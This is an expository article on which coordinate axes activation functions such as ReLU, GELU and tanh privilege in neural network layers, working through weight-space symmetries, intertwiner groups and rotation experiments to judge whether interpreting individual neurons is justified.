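# Which neuron basis activation functions privilege, and whether it justifies neuron-level interpretability

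## What would make a neuron's axis special?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, often studies these numbers one at a time. A researcher picks a neuron, collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. This practice assumes that the neurons' values are a better way to describe the layer than other sets of numbers that carry exactly the same information. Researchers usually express this assumption by saying that the layer has a *privileged basis*, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other axes in the same space. Brown, Vyas and Bansal note in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023)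 that interpretability work often takes this for granted, at least for layers that apply some operation to each neuron separately.

### Layers, axes and rotations

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. If the layer has two neurons, the vector is a point on a plane. The first neuron's value gives the point's position along the horizontal axis, and the second neuron's value gives its position along the vertical axis. A layer with thousands of neurons works the same way in a space with thousands of dimensions.

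A basis is a set of axes that gives every point in the space exactly one set of coordinates. The neurons' axes form the neuron basis, but the space has infinitely many other bases. The point (3, 3) lies three units along each of two perpendicular axes. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (4.24, 0), because it now lies on the first axis.

A rotation turns all the points together about the origin, changing their coordinates but preserving the distances and angles between them. The term usually includes reflections, which also preserve distances and angles. Reading a neuron means measuring how far a point lies along that neuron's axis, while reading some other direction means taking a weighted sum of all the neurons. Both are equally easy to compute, so the preference for neurons needs a reason.

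### A network in which any axes will do

In a network with no activation function between its layers, there is no reason for a neuron's axis to be special. Brown and colleagues use the example f(x) = W₂W₁x, which has two layers of weights. The matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations, and W₂ turns those into the output. Each row of W₁ holds the weights one neuron uses to add up its inputs, and each row of W₂ does the same for one output.

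For example, let the input be the brightness of a left pixel, L, and a right pixel, R. Let W₁ have rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), so the first hidden neuron computes 5L and the second computes 5R. Let W₂ have rows (1, 2) and (2, −1).

Now suppose we rotate the hidden layer by about 53 degrees, using the matrix O with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The first neuron becomes 0.6 × 5L − 0.8 × 5R, which is 3L − 4R, and the second becomes 4L + 3R. To compensate, we replace W₂ with W₂O⁻¹, where O⁻¹ rotates by the same angle in the opposite direction. The new second matrix has rows (−1, 2) and (2, 1).

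| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 (h₁) | 5L | 3L − 4R |
| Hidden neuron 2 (h₂) | 5R | 4L + 3R |
| Output 1 | h₁ + 2h₂ = 5L + 10R | −h₁ + 2h₂ = 5L + 10R |
| Output 2 | 2h₁ − h₂ = 10L − 5R | 2h₁ + h₂ = 10L − 5R |
| Hidden values when L = R = 3 | 15 and 15 | −3 and 21 |
| Outputs when L = R = 3 | 45 and 15 | 45 and 15 |

The two networks give the same outputs for every input, but a researcher who examines them will report a left-pixel detector and a right-pixel detector in the first, and a neuron for the contrast between the pixels and a neuron for their overall brightness in the second. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours one report over the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that in a linear network any invertible matrix can replace O, not just a rotation, including one that stretches and skews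 the space. The result also holds when each neuron has a bias, a constant added to its sum.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general principle behind this in terms of weights. If a quantity changes under a transformation that leaves the network's function unchanged, it is a property of the particular weights and not of the function they compute. In a linear network, this is true of what a single neuron responds to.

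### What a nonlinearity changes

Practical networks place an activation function between the two matrices. A common one is ReLU, which acts on one neuron at a time, leaving positive numbers alone and replacing negative numbers with zero. ReLU makes no difference in the original network above, since brightness is never negative and so neither is 5L or 5R, but it does make a difference in the rotated network, where a neuron's value can be negative.

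In the rotated hidden layer, an image with L = 3 and R = 3 gives (−3, 21), and an image with L = 0 and R = 7 gives (−28, 21). ReLU turns both into (0, 21), so the rotated network must give both images the same output. The original network outputs 45 and 15 for the first image and 70 and −35 for the second, so no choice of W₂ can undo the rotation and reproduce both results.

So the axes along which ReLU acts are now part of what the network computes. A nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes only if it operates along them, as ReLU does by acting on each coordinate separately. Zhao and colleagues also describe radial activation functions, which are nonlinear but scale the whole activation vector by an amount that depends only on its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating it before applying a radial function gives the same result as rotating it afterward, and the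 next matrix can undo the rotation as before.

### The symmetries that remain

A *weight-space symmetry* is a change to a network's weights that leaves the function it computes exactly the same, for every input. The rotation of the linear network is one. ReLU rules out that rotation but still allows others, and they are easiest to see in the form in which Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write a network with one hidden layer:

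f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Each term is one neuron. It weights the input by w, adds its bias b, applies the activation function σ and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights a.

Reordering a layer's neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. This is called *permutation symmetry*, and it holds for any activation function that treats all neurons alike. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, so the label "neuron 7" has no consistent meaning across networks.

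ReLU also permits *positive rescaling*. Multiplying its input by any positive factor c multiplies its output by c, so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function the network computes. In the example, the left-pixel neuron could compute 10L instead of 5L if its outgoing weights fell from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1. A negative factor would not work, because ReLU would then set to zero the values it used to keep. The raw size of a ReLU neuron's activation therefore means little by itself, but positive rescaling doesn't change which inputs activate the neuron.

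Permutation swaps axes, and rescaling changes the units marked on them. Neither turns an axis into a mixture of several neurons, as a rotation generally does. The set of matrices that can pass through a given activation function in this way can be determined exactly. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) calls this set the function's intertwiner group.

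### Three claims under one word

The argument so far concerns what the architecture permits, but writers who call a basis privileged often mean more than that. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines a privileged basis as one where some aspect of the architecture encourages features (properties of the input that the network represents) to align with the axes. This definition combines a fact about the architecture with an expectation about what training will produce. Calling a basis privileged can therefore involve at least three claims, which need different evidence.

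A neuron's axis could be special because the architecture treats it differently from other directions. This can be tested mathematically by checking whether the rest of the network can compensate for any rotation of the activations. If it can, the architecture doesn't privilege the axes. In the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, Elhage and colleagues consider the basis privileged for the MLP activations (the values just after the nonlinearity in each feed-forward block) but not for the residual stream (the running sum of vectors that every block reads from and adds to).

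Another claim is that independently trained networks arrive at the same axes. Testing this requires at least two networks and, because of permutation symmetry, a way to match their neurons first. The last claim is that the axes match concepts people can name, such as a curve in an image or a plural noun. Testing this requires a list of concepts from outside the network. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) call these two claims convergence and content, and describe them as independent. They test both by rotating the activations at random and checking whether the match with the other network, or with the concept, gets worse.

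None of the three logically implies another. ReLU makes the neuron axes special in every network that uses it, but two training runs can still find different neurons. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on the XOR task, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Different random starting weights led to six distinct solutions. These fell into two families, and the patterns of similarity among their hidden responses were nearly uncorrelated between the families. Axes can also match across networks when the architecture favours none of them, since the training procedure may favour some. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) suspect in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights, does this. De Varda and colleagues find that residual-stream axes match across language models slightly better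 than random rotations of them do.

Neurons can be nameable without having either of the other two properties. The original linear network had a perfect left-pixel detector even though its architecture treated all directions alike. A second network with neurons for the sum and the difference of the pixels would be just as easy to describe, but its neurons would not match those of the first. Every training run might also produce the same neuron even though it is a weighted sum of thousands of pixels that nobody could name.

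*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks are sufficiently minimal and their task is sufficiently hard, in senses the paper defines formally, then a linear resemblance between adjacent layers forces their individual units to match. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports experiments with new activation functions that singled out axes other than the neurons' own. After training, the activations clustered only around the new axes. This is good evidence that the activation function influences where activations cluster, though a cluster along an axis need not correspond to any concept.

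### Neurons with several meanings

In practice, a privileged axis often has no single meaning that we can name. A *polysemantic neuron*, for example, responds to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in a vision network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small ReLU networks. When each feature was present in few enough inputs, a network represented five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Five directions cannot all lie on two axes, so some neurons must help represent several features.

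A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to find such directions. It is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a much larger learned dictionary, and each entry has its own direction. In the usual form, given in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder subtracts a bias from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix with many more rows than the layer has neurons, adds a second bias, and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU to get the strength of each entry.

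De Varda and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not show that the neuron axes are arbitrary. A neuron may respond to several things and still favour some of them more strongly than a random direction, which mixes all the neurons, would. The relevant comparison is with random directions, so a neuron's axis can be special even if the neuron has no single clean meaning.

### What depends on the answer

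If the axes of a layer are arbitrary, a researcher learns no more from single neurons than from random directions. An apparent concept neuron might still turn up, as the left-pixel detector did, but a search through random directions would probably do as well. Only methods that look for directions or subspaces without regard to the axes would then be justified.

If the axes are not arbitrary, methods that ignore rotations miss a meaningful difference between networks. Khosla and Williams (2023) observe in *Soft Matching Distance* that the popular measures of similarity between networks all ignore rotations. One of them, representational similarity analysis, compares how alike a network's responses are to each pair of inputs. In the linear example, the original hidden vectors for the two images used earlier are (15, 15) and (0, 35). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives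 525, a standard measure of how far two vectors point the same way. The rotated vectors, (−3, 21) and (−28, 21), also give 525. A method built on such products therefore cannot distinguish a layer that detects left and right pixels from one that detects contrast and overall brightness.

Ignoring rotations is appropriate when comparing linear networks, because the rotation doesn't affect the function. When a coordinate-wise nonlinearity follows, however, a measure that ignores rotations may discard something the computation depends on. Khosla and Williams therefore propose measures that allow neurons to be reordered but not mixed. For two networks of equal size, the measure searches over reorderings of the neurons for the closest match, whereas older measures search over all rotations.

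## Which changes of coordinates pass through an activation function?

In a linear network, the next matrix can undo any rotation of a hidden layer. With an activation function between the two matrices, the rotation first has to get through the function in a form that a matrix can still undo. Godfrey and colleagues define the changes of coordinates for which this works. Let σ be an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, and let A be an invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can reverse. Then A belongs to the *intertwiner group* of σ if there is an invertible matrix B such that

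σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every vector x.

The left side changes the coordinates with A before applying σ, while the right side applies σ and then changes the coordinates with B. For example, suppose A swaps two neurons and doubles one of them, turning (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 2x₁). ReLU then gives (ReLU(x₂), 2ReLU(x₁)), because doubling a number before ReLU has the same effect as doubling it afterward. Applying A after ReLU gives the same vector, so A is in ReLU's group and B equals A.

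In a group, combining two members or inverting one always gives another member. If A₁ passes through σ as B₁ and A₂ passes through as B₂, then σ(A₁A₂x) = B₁σ(A₂x) = B₁B₂σ(x), so A₁A₂ passes through as B₁B₂.

Each A has only one candidate for B. With ReLU, we can find it by letting x be a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. ReLU leaves this vector unchanged, and multiplying a matrix by it picks out one column, so each column of B must equal ReLU of the matching column of A. For other functions, Godfrey and colleagues give the formula B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on every entry of A and I. The formula works only if σ(I) is invertible, which it is for the common activation functions.

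### How the two matrices cancel

Suppose a hidden layer computes h = σ(W₁x + b₁), and the next layer computes W₂h + b₂. We choose an A from the group of σ and replace W₁ with AW₁ and b₁ with Ab₁. The hidden layer now produces

σ(AW₁x + Ab₁) = σ(A(W₁x + b₁)) = Bσ(W₁x + b₁) = Bh.

If we also replace W₂ with W₂B⁻¹, the next layer computes W₂B⁻¹Bh + b₂, which equals W₂h + b₂. The hidden activations change from h to Bh, but the network's output stays the same for every input.

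In the two-pixel network from earlier, the hidden neurons compute 5L and 5R. If we apply a matrix that swaps them and doubles the L neuron, they compute 5R and 10L. Changing the rows of the second weight matrix from (1, 2) and (2, −1) to (2, 0.5) and (−1, 1) keeps the outputs at 5L + 10R and 10L − 5R. A researcher would still find one neuron for each pixel, but in the opposite order and with the L neuron responding twice as strongly.

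In a deeper network, each hidden layer can have a different A. The weight matrix Wᵢ of layer i becomes AᵢWᵢBᵢ₋₁⁻¹, and the bias bᵢ becomes Aᵢbᵢ. The factor Bᵢ₋₁⁻¹ undoes the previous layer's change of coordinates, and Aᵢ applies a new one. The network's input and output keep their original coordinates.

This derivation assumes that each layer feeds only the next one. Residual connections, which carry a layer's activations past later layers, restrict the allowed changes of coordinates. The group also leaves out some other ways to rewrite a network, such as those that require changing the next layer's bias.

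### Why a 45-degree rotation cannot pass through ReLU

Let A be a rotation by 45 degrees, and consider the inputs (1, 0) and (1, −1).

- ReLU turns both inputs into (1, 0), so Bσ(x) must be the same vector for both.
- Rotating first gives (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves these two different vectors as they are, so no B exists.

No function, linear or not, can map (1, 0) to two different outputs. The original layer discards the difference between these inputs, while the rotated layer keeps it. The reverse happened in the earlier pixel example, where the rotated layer gave the same activations for two images that the original layer distinguished. Rotating the input to ReLU therefore changes which information the layer keeps.

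### The general theorem

Godfrey and colleagues prove that changes of coordinates that mix neurons do not pass through almost any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time. Their theorem applies if the function is continuous, has a well-defined slope except at finitely many points, and its graph is not a straight line. Every matrix in the function's group is then a permutation matrix, which reorders the neurons, multiplied by a diagonal matrix, which scales each neuron separately.

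The proof compares slopes. Let aᵢⱼ be the entry of A in row i and column j, and let bᵢⱼ be the matching entry of B. For the i-th neuron, the equation σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) becomes

σ(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) = bᵢ₁σ(x₁) + … + bᵢₙσ(xₙ).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to one input, xⱼ. Writing σ′ for the slope of σ, we get

aᵢⱼσ′(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) = bᵢⱼσ′(xⱼ).

The right side depends only on xⱼ. Suppose row i of A mixes two neurons, so aᵢⱼ and some other entry aᵢₖ are both nonzero. If we hold xⱼ fixed and vary xₖ, the right side stays constant while the sum inside σ′ on the left takes every possible value. The slope of σ must then be the same everywhere, so its graph is a straight line.

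So each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, no row can be all zeros, so each row has exactly one. No two of these entries can be in the same column, since one row would then be a multiple of the other and A would not be invertible. A therefore only reorders the neurons and scales each one.

If σ acts on a mixture of neurons, the effect of changing one neuron generally depends on the values of the others. Each neuron instead adds a separate term to the sum when a matrix mixes the neurons after σ has acted. The two results can agree for all inputs only if σ has a constant slope.

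In any layer with such a function, the neighbouring weight matrices can't compensate for a rotation that mixes neurons, so the architecture treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to ReLU, and it also applies to smooth functions with no corner at zero.

### What each function allows

The theorem reduces the remaining problem to a single neuron: for which factors a is there a factor b such that σ(ax) = bσ(x) for every number x? In *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024) state the result in this form and use it to work out the groups for tanh and sine. The other entries below come from Godfrey and colleagues.

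| Activation function | What A may do | Matching change after the function |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(x) = x | Any invertible change, including mixing neurons | The same change, B = A |
| ReLU | Reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number | b = a |
| LeakyReLU | The same as for ReLU | b = a |
| Sigmoid | Reorder neurons | b = 1 |
| tanh | Reorder neurons and flip their signs | b = a |
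| GELU | Reorder neurons | b = 1 |
| Gaussian | Reorder neurons and flip their signs | b = 1 |
| xᵈ, with d at least 2 | Reorder neurons and multiply each by any nonzero number | b = aᵈ |

Most of the table can be derived by substituting a few values of x. LeakyReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero. If a were negative, the equation would give b = sa at x = 1 and a = sb at x = −1. Together these imply s² = 1, which is impossible for a slope between 0 and 1, so a cannot be negative.

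The sigmoid function maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and its value at zero is ½. At x = 0, the equation becomes ½ = b × ½, so b is 1. Since the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, ax must equal x for every x, so a is also 1.

The tanh function is S-shaped, runs from −1 to 1, and satisfies tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore leaves the network's output unchanged if the signs of its outgoing weights are also reversed. Scaling the incoming weights and bias by other factors fails because it changes the curve's width but not its limits of −1 and 1. The Gaussian is a bell curve centred on zero, so the same sign reversal doesn't change the neuron's output, and the outgoing weights stay as they are.

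With xᵈ, the scaling factors before and after the function can be very different. If d is 3, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias multiplies its output by 8, so its outgoing weights must be divided by 8 to keep the network's output the same.

Researchers had found several of these symmetries separately before Godfrey and colleagues derived them by one method. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trace permutation symmetry to work by Hecht-Nielsen, and the sign flips of tanh networks to Chen and colleagues. They also tested whether accounting for such symmetries helps when one network takes another's weights as input. In one test, each input network used sine, which allows the same sign flips as tanh, and had been trained to reproduce a single picture of an item of clothing. The second network had to classify the type of clothing from the weights alone. A design that accounted for both reordering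 and sign flips was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best of four earlier designs that accounted only for reordering.

That result suggests that the sign of a sine neuron varies between trained networks for reasons unrelated to what they compute. A neuron's scale can vary in the same way. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) subtract each neuron's average activation and divide by its standard deviation before comparing two networks, which removes differences in scale. This made it easier to connect part of one language network to part of another without further training.

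The symmetry group describes only which weights give the same function, and training may still favor some of those weights over others. Godfrey and colleagues point out that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, makes some scales of a ReLU neuron preferable to others.

### GELU and the size of a neuron

GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x. This probability is nearly 1 for large positive x and nearly 0 for large negative x, so GELU is close to ReLU far from zero. Near zero, GELU curves where ReLU has a corner.

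Rescaling a neuron moves its inputs to a different part of that bend. A factor a passes through GELU only if axΦ(ax) = bxΦ(x) for some constant b and every x. Dividing both sides by x gives aΦ(ax) = bΦ(x). As x approaches zero, Φ(ax) and Φ(x) both approach one half, so a and b must be equal. This leaves Φ(ax) = Φ(x), and because Φ always increases, a must be 1. The same argument works for SiLU, which replaces Φ with the sigmoid function.

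With GELU, the difference between scaling the input and scaling the output depends on the input. For an input of 1, doubling before GELU gives 1.95, whereas doubling after it gives 1.68. For an input of 5, both give 10.00 to two decimal places.

Godfrey and colleagues measured the average mismatch using inputs from a standard normal distribution, which they take to be roughly what an activation function receives in a network that normalises its activations. For each factor λ, they estimated the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λx) and λGELU(x). When λ is large, this difference is about 0.127λ and the root-mean-square size of GELU(λx) is about 0.71λ, so the mismatch is about 18% of the output. That is too large to ignore, although most of it comes from inputs near the bend.

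In a GELU network, the scale of a neuron's incoming weights affects the shape of the function it computes. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias by λ and divide the outgoing weights by λ, a neuron with pre-activation x contributes xΦ(λx) instead of xΦ(x). A larger λ makes the bend sharper, and the function approaches ReLU. The scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary because its corner has the same shape at every scale.

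### Can the symmetries reveal the axes?

The general theorem describes which changes of coordinates are allowed, given the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues also ask whether, conversely, the axes can be recovered from ReLU's group. Their answer uses rays, which are half-lines that start at the origin. The coordinate rays are the positive halves of the neuron axes.

They prove that ReLU's group consists of exactly those invertible matrices that send coordinate rays to coordinate rays. Conversely, they prove that if every matrix in ReLU's group sends each ray in a finite collection to a ray in that collection, then every ray in the collection lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction.

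The ray through (1, 1) mixes two neurons. ReLU's group includes multiplying the first neuron by any positive number t, which moves this ray to the one through (t, 1). Each t gives a different direction, so no finite collection can contain all these rays. A ray along the first neuron's axis stays where it is, because multiplying the first coordinate of (1, 0) by t gives (t, 0), which lies on the same ray.

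Someone who knew ReLU's group could therefore find the neuron axes without knowing which directions the neurons read. Godfrey and colleagues say this might justify interpreting individual neurons, and they test the idea separately by rotating activations and counting recognisable concepts.

The argument doesn't carry over to GELU. With three neurons, GELU's group contains only their six reorderings. These preserve the set of coordinate rays, but also the set of rays through (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For example, swapping the first two neurons leaves (1, 1, 0) unchanged and exchanges the other two vectors. These three vectors also form a basis, so the group alone gives no reason to choose the neuron axes over them.

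Applying every reordering of a GELU layer's n neurons to any other ray also produces a finite collection of rays that the group preserves, because there are only finitely many reorderings. Sigmoid, tanh and Gaussian layers have the same problem, since their groups are also finite.

GELU's axes are no less special than ReLU's. GELU restricts changes of coordinates more than ReLU does, because it fixes even the scale of each neuron. The recovery argument for ReLU relies on stretching neurons, which moves every direction except the axes. GELU doesn't allow this stretching, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

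A better test is whether one could rewrite the network so that its neurons read along the alternative directions. With three neurons, the required matrix A has rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each row has two nonzero entries, so by the general theorem A cannot pass through GELU or ReLU. The case for privileged neuron axes therefore depends on the general theorem, not on whether the axes can be recovered from the group.

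### Activation functions with other axes, or none

The theorem concerns functions that act along the neuron axes, but a network's designer can choose other axes. For example, we can rotate a vector with R⁻¹, apply a function σ such as tanh to each coordinate, and rotate the result back with R. The combined function Rσ(R⁻¹x) acts along the rotated axes. If A belongs to the group of σ, then RAR⁻¹ belongs to the group of the combined function, so R rotates the special directions too.

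The activation functions in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* use this freedom. One version measures how far the input points along each of several chosen directions, sets negative values to zero, applies tanh, and then sums the directions, weighted by the results. An experimenter can rotate the chosen directions freely, which made the clustering test described earlier possible. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird describes the special directions of a standard activation function as an absolute frame around which activations may organise. Bird separates this direct influence from possible effects of the training algorithm and the connections between neurons.

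The radial functions described earlier have no special directions at all. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, calls such functions isotropic and studies those of the form

f(x) = σ(‖x‖) x/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector. For every rotation R, f(Rx) = Rf(x).

For example, let σ be tanh and let x be (1, 0), which has length 1. The function returns (0.76, 0), and rotating this by 45 degrees gives (0.54, 0.54). If we rotate first, the input is (0.71, 0.71), also of length 1, and the function gives the same (0.54, 0.54). Ordinary tanh, applied to each coordinate, gives (0.61, 0.61) if we rotate first.

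In a network with isotropic activation functions, one can rewrite a layer so that each neuron connects to just one neuron in the next layer. Any weight matrix is the product of a rotation, a diagonal matrix and another rotation. If there is an isotropic function on each side of the matrix, one rotation can move back into the previous weight matrix and the other can move forward into the next, leaving only the diagonal matrix between the two functions. Bird did this to a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs in image classifiers with several variants of an isotropic tanh. The outputs changed by less than 0.001% on average, which Bird attributes to numerical rounding.

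The two versions of such a network compute the same function, but one has 10,000 connections in that layer and the other has 100. An individual neuron's connections, like the direction it reads, depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Bird suggests choosing the axes after training, for example by looking for directions whose activations are statistically independent.

Isotropic functions are a useful contrast with standard ones, but they are not yet an established alternative. Bird tested them only in fully connected networks and did not try to match the performance of standard activation functions. There is also no general proof that isotropic networks can approximate any continuous function, although there is one for standard networks.

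### Rotating a trained network

The theorem implies that the next weight matrix can't exactly compensate for rotating a layer. But a network can classify images well without computing exactly the same function, and the later layers might learn to use the rotated activations in a different way. Two experiments tested this by rotating part of a trained network, freezing that part and retraining the rest.

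Godfrey and colleagues trained a small five-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The baseline accuracy was about 87%. Each channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so they treated channels as the neurons and applied the same change of coordinates at every position.

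They picked one layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a random matrix A. In one condition, A came from ReLU's group, so it reordered the channels and multiplied each by a random positive number. In the other, A was a random rotation that mixed all the channels. They then froze every layer up to and including the altered one, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs and measured how much accuracy the network had lost. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

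The networks lost significantly less accuracy when the change came from ReLU's group than when it was a rotation. Both conditions disrupt the signals that the later layers had learned to use and allow the same amount of retraining, so disruption alone is unlikely to have caused the damage. The difference is that the next weight matrix can exactly reverse a change from the group but not a typical rotation.

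Brown and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a network of the same type that had reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated the first layer at random just before its activation function, froze it and retrained all the layers after it. They then rotated the second layer, froze the first two and retrained the rest, and so on through the network. In a separate version, they rotated and froze only one layer at a time.

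Retraining did not repair the damage in either version, and the error was larger when the rotation came later in the network. The successively rotated networks had errors similar to those of networks whose early layers had kept random, untrained weights. Rotating the trained layers had apparently removed most of the benefit of training them, even though a rotation by itself preserves all the information in a layer. The damage must come from the ReLU that follows, which sets negative values to zero along axes that no longer match the ones the layer learned to use.

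Rotation did less damage in the first few layers than in later ones. This is only weak evidence that the axes of the early layers matter less, because earlier research had found that random weights in the first layers of a vision network do little harm, so a rotation there has less learned structure to destroy.

Both experiments rotated a layer after training, so they show that a trained ReLU network depends on its axes, but not that training could have succeeded only with those axes. If a fixed rotation had been in place from the start, the network could have learned weights that compensated for it, since multiplying a weight matrix by a rotation gives another weight matrix.

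## Can a network be rewritten with different neurons and still compute the same function?

The intertwiner group contains the changes of coordinates that pass through an activation function regardless of the network's other weights, so Godfrey and colleagues call them "built-in" symmetries. A particular network can have more symmetries, because its outgoing weights may combine the neurons so as to cancel a change outside the group. Some of these extra symmetries replace the neurons with different ones, so the function the network computes does not determine what a neuron responds to, even if the activation function acts on one neuron at a time.

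### A rotation that survives squaring

Suppose each hidden neuron squares its input, and a single output adds up the neurons with equal weights. The network then computes

f(x) = (w₁·x)² + … + (wₙ·x)² = ‖Wx‖²,

where the rows of W are the neurons' incoming weights. This is the squared length of the vector Wx. A rotation O preserves lengths, so replacing W with OW gives different neurons and the same output for every input.

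In the two-pixel network, squaring the neurons 5L and 5R and adding the results would give 25L² + 25R². The rotation used earlier turns these neurons into 3L − 4R and 4L + 3R. Their squares are 9L² − 24LR + 16R² and 16L² + 24LR + 9R², which also add up to 25L² + 25R².

The general theorem still holds, because it concerns the whole vector of activations. The squares of the rotated neurons contain LR terms, which no matrix can produce from 25L² and 25R². A single output can still match because it depends only on the sum of the squares, where the LR terms cancel.

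If that one output gives the neurons unequal positive weights, we can still rotate them after rescaling each neuron until its outgoing weight is 1. A second output can prevent this. Suppose it is the first neuron plus twice the second, or 25L² + 50R². The rotated neurons can't produce this output, because their −24LR and +24LR terms cancel only with equal weights, and equal weights produce only multiples of L² + R².

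The same reasoning works for larger layers. In a network with as many neurons as inputs and two outputs, xᵀQ₁x and xᵀQ₂x, the neurons' incoming weight vectors are eigenvectors of Q₁Q₂⁻¹ if they are linearly independent and all outgoing weights are nonzero. Each eigenvalue is the ratio of one neuron's two outgoing weights. If all the ratios differ, the outputs determine every neuron up to order and scale.

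*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) summarises recent work on polynomial activations, which found that when the power is high enough, typical networks have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons.

### Reversing a neuron

ReLU's group does not allow negative scaling factors, but a ReLU network can sometimes reverse the direction its neurons read. This follows from the identity

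ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation z, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). For z = 3 the right side is 3 + 0, and for z = −3 it is −3 + 3. We can therefore reverse the signs of the neuron's incoming weights and bias without changing the network's function, provided that other neurons supply the missing z. This term is a linear function of the layer's input, plus a constant if the neuron has a bias.

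GELU and SiLU obey the same identity. For GELU, Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), so GELU(−z) = −z(1 − Φ(z)) = GELU(z) − z. Theiss and colleagues explain the pattern by writing each of the three functions as z/2 plus an even function, which takes the same value at z and −z. Reversing the input's sign therefore changes only the z/2 term. They find that softplus can also be split this way, but ELU and Mish cannot.

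Their example network has one input and three ReLU neurons, and it computes a tent-shaped function. The output is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and returns to zero at x = 1.

| | Original network | Reversed network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (h₁) | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(−x − 1) |
| Neuron 2 (h₂) | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) |
| Neuron 3 (h₃) | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(1 − x) |
| Output | h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ | h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ |
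| Activations at x = 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 and 0 | 0, 0 and 0.5 |
| Output at x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tent function can be computed by a network of three ReLU neurons, ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). Reversing the sign of each neuron's input gives a different network, ReLU(−x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x + 1), that computes the same function. Each reversal subtracts a linear term from the output, and the three terms, x + 1, −2x and x − 1, add up to zero. Reversing only one neuron would change the output, because the other two terms would not be there to cancel its term. Both networks need all three neurons, because the tent's slope changes at three points and a ReLU neuron can change it at only one. A researcher would find neurons that activate above −1, 0 and 1 in the first network and below those thresholds in the second, so the function determines the thresholds but not the side on which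 each neuron is active.

In a deeper network, some neurons can absorb the linear terms by themselves. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, use the fact that every ReLU layer after the first receives nonnegative inputs. A neuron there with nonnegative incoming weights and bias does not switch off, so it acts as a linear function. Changing these linear neurons can compensate when other neurons in the layer reverse.

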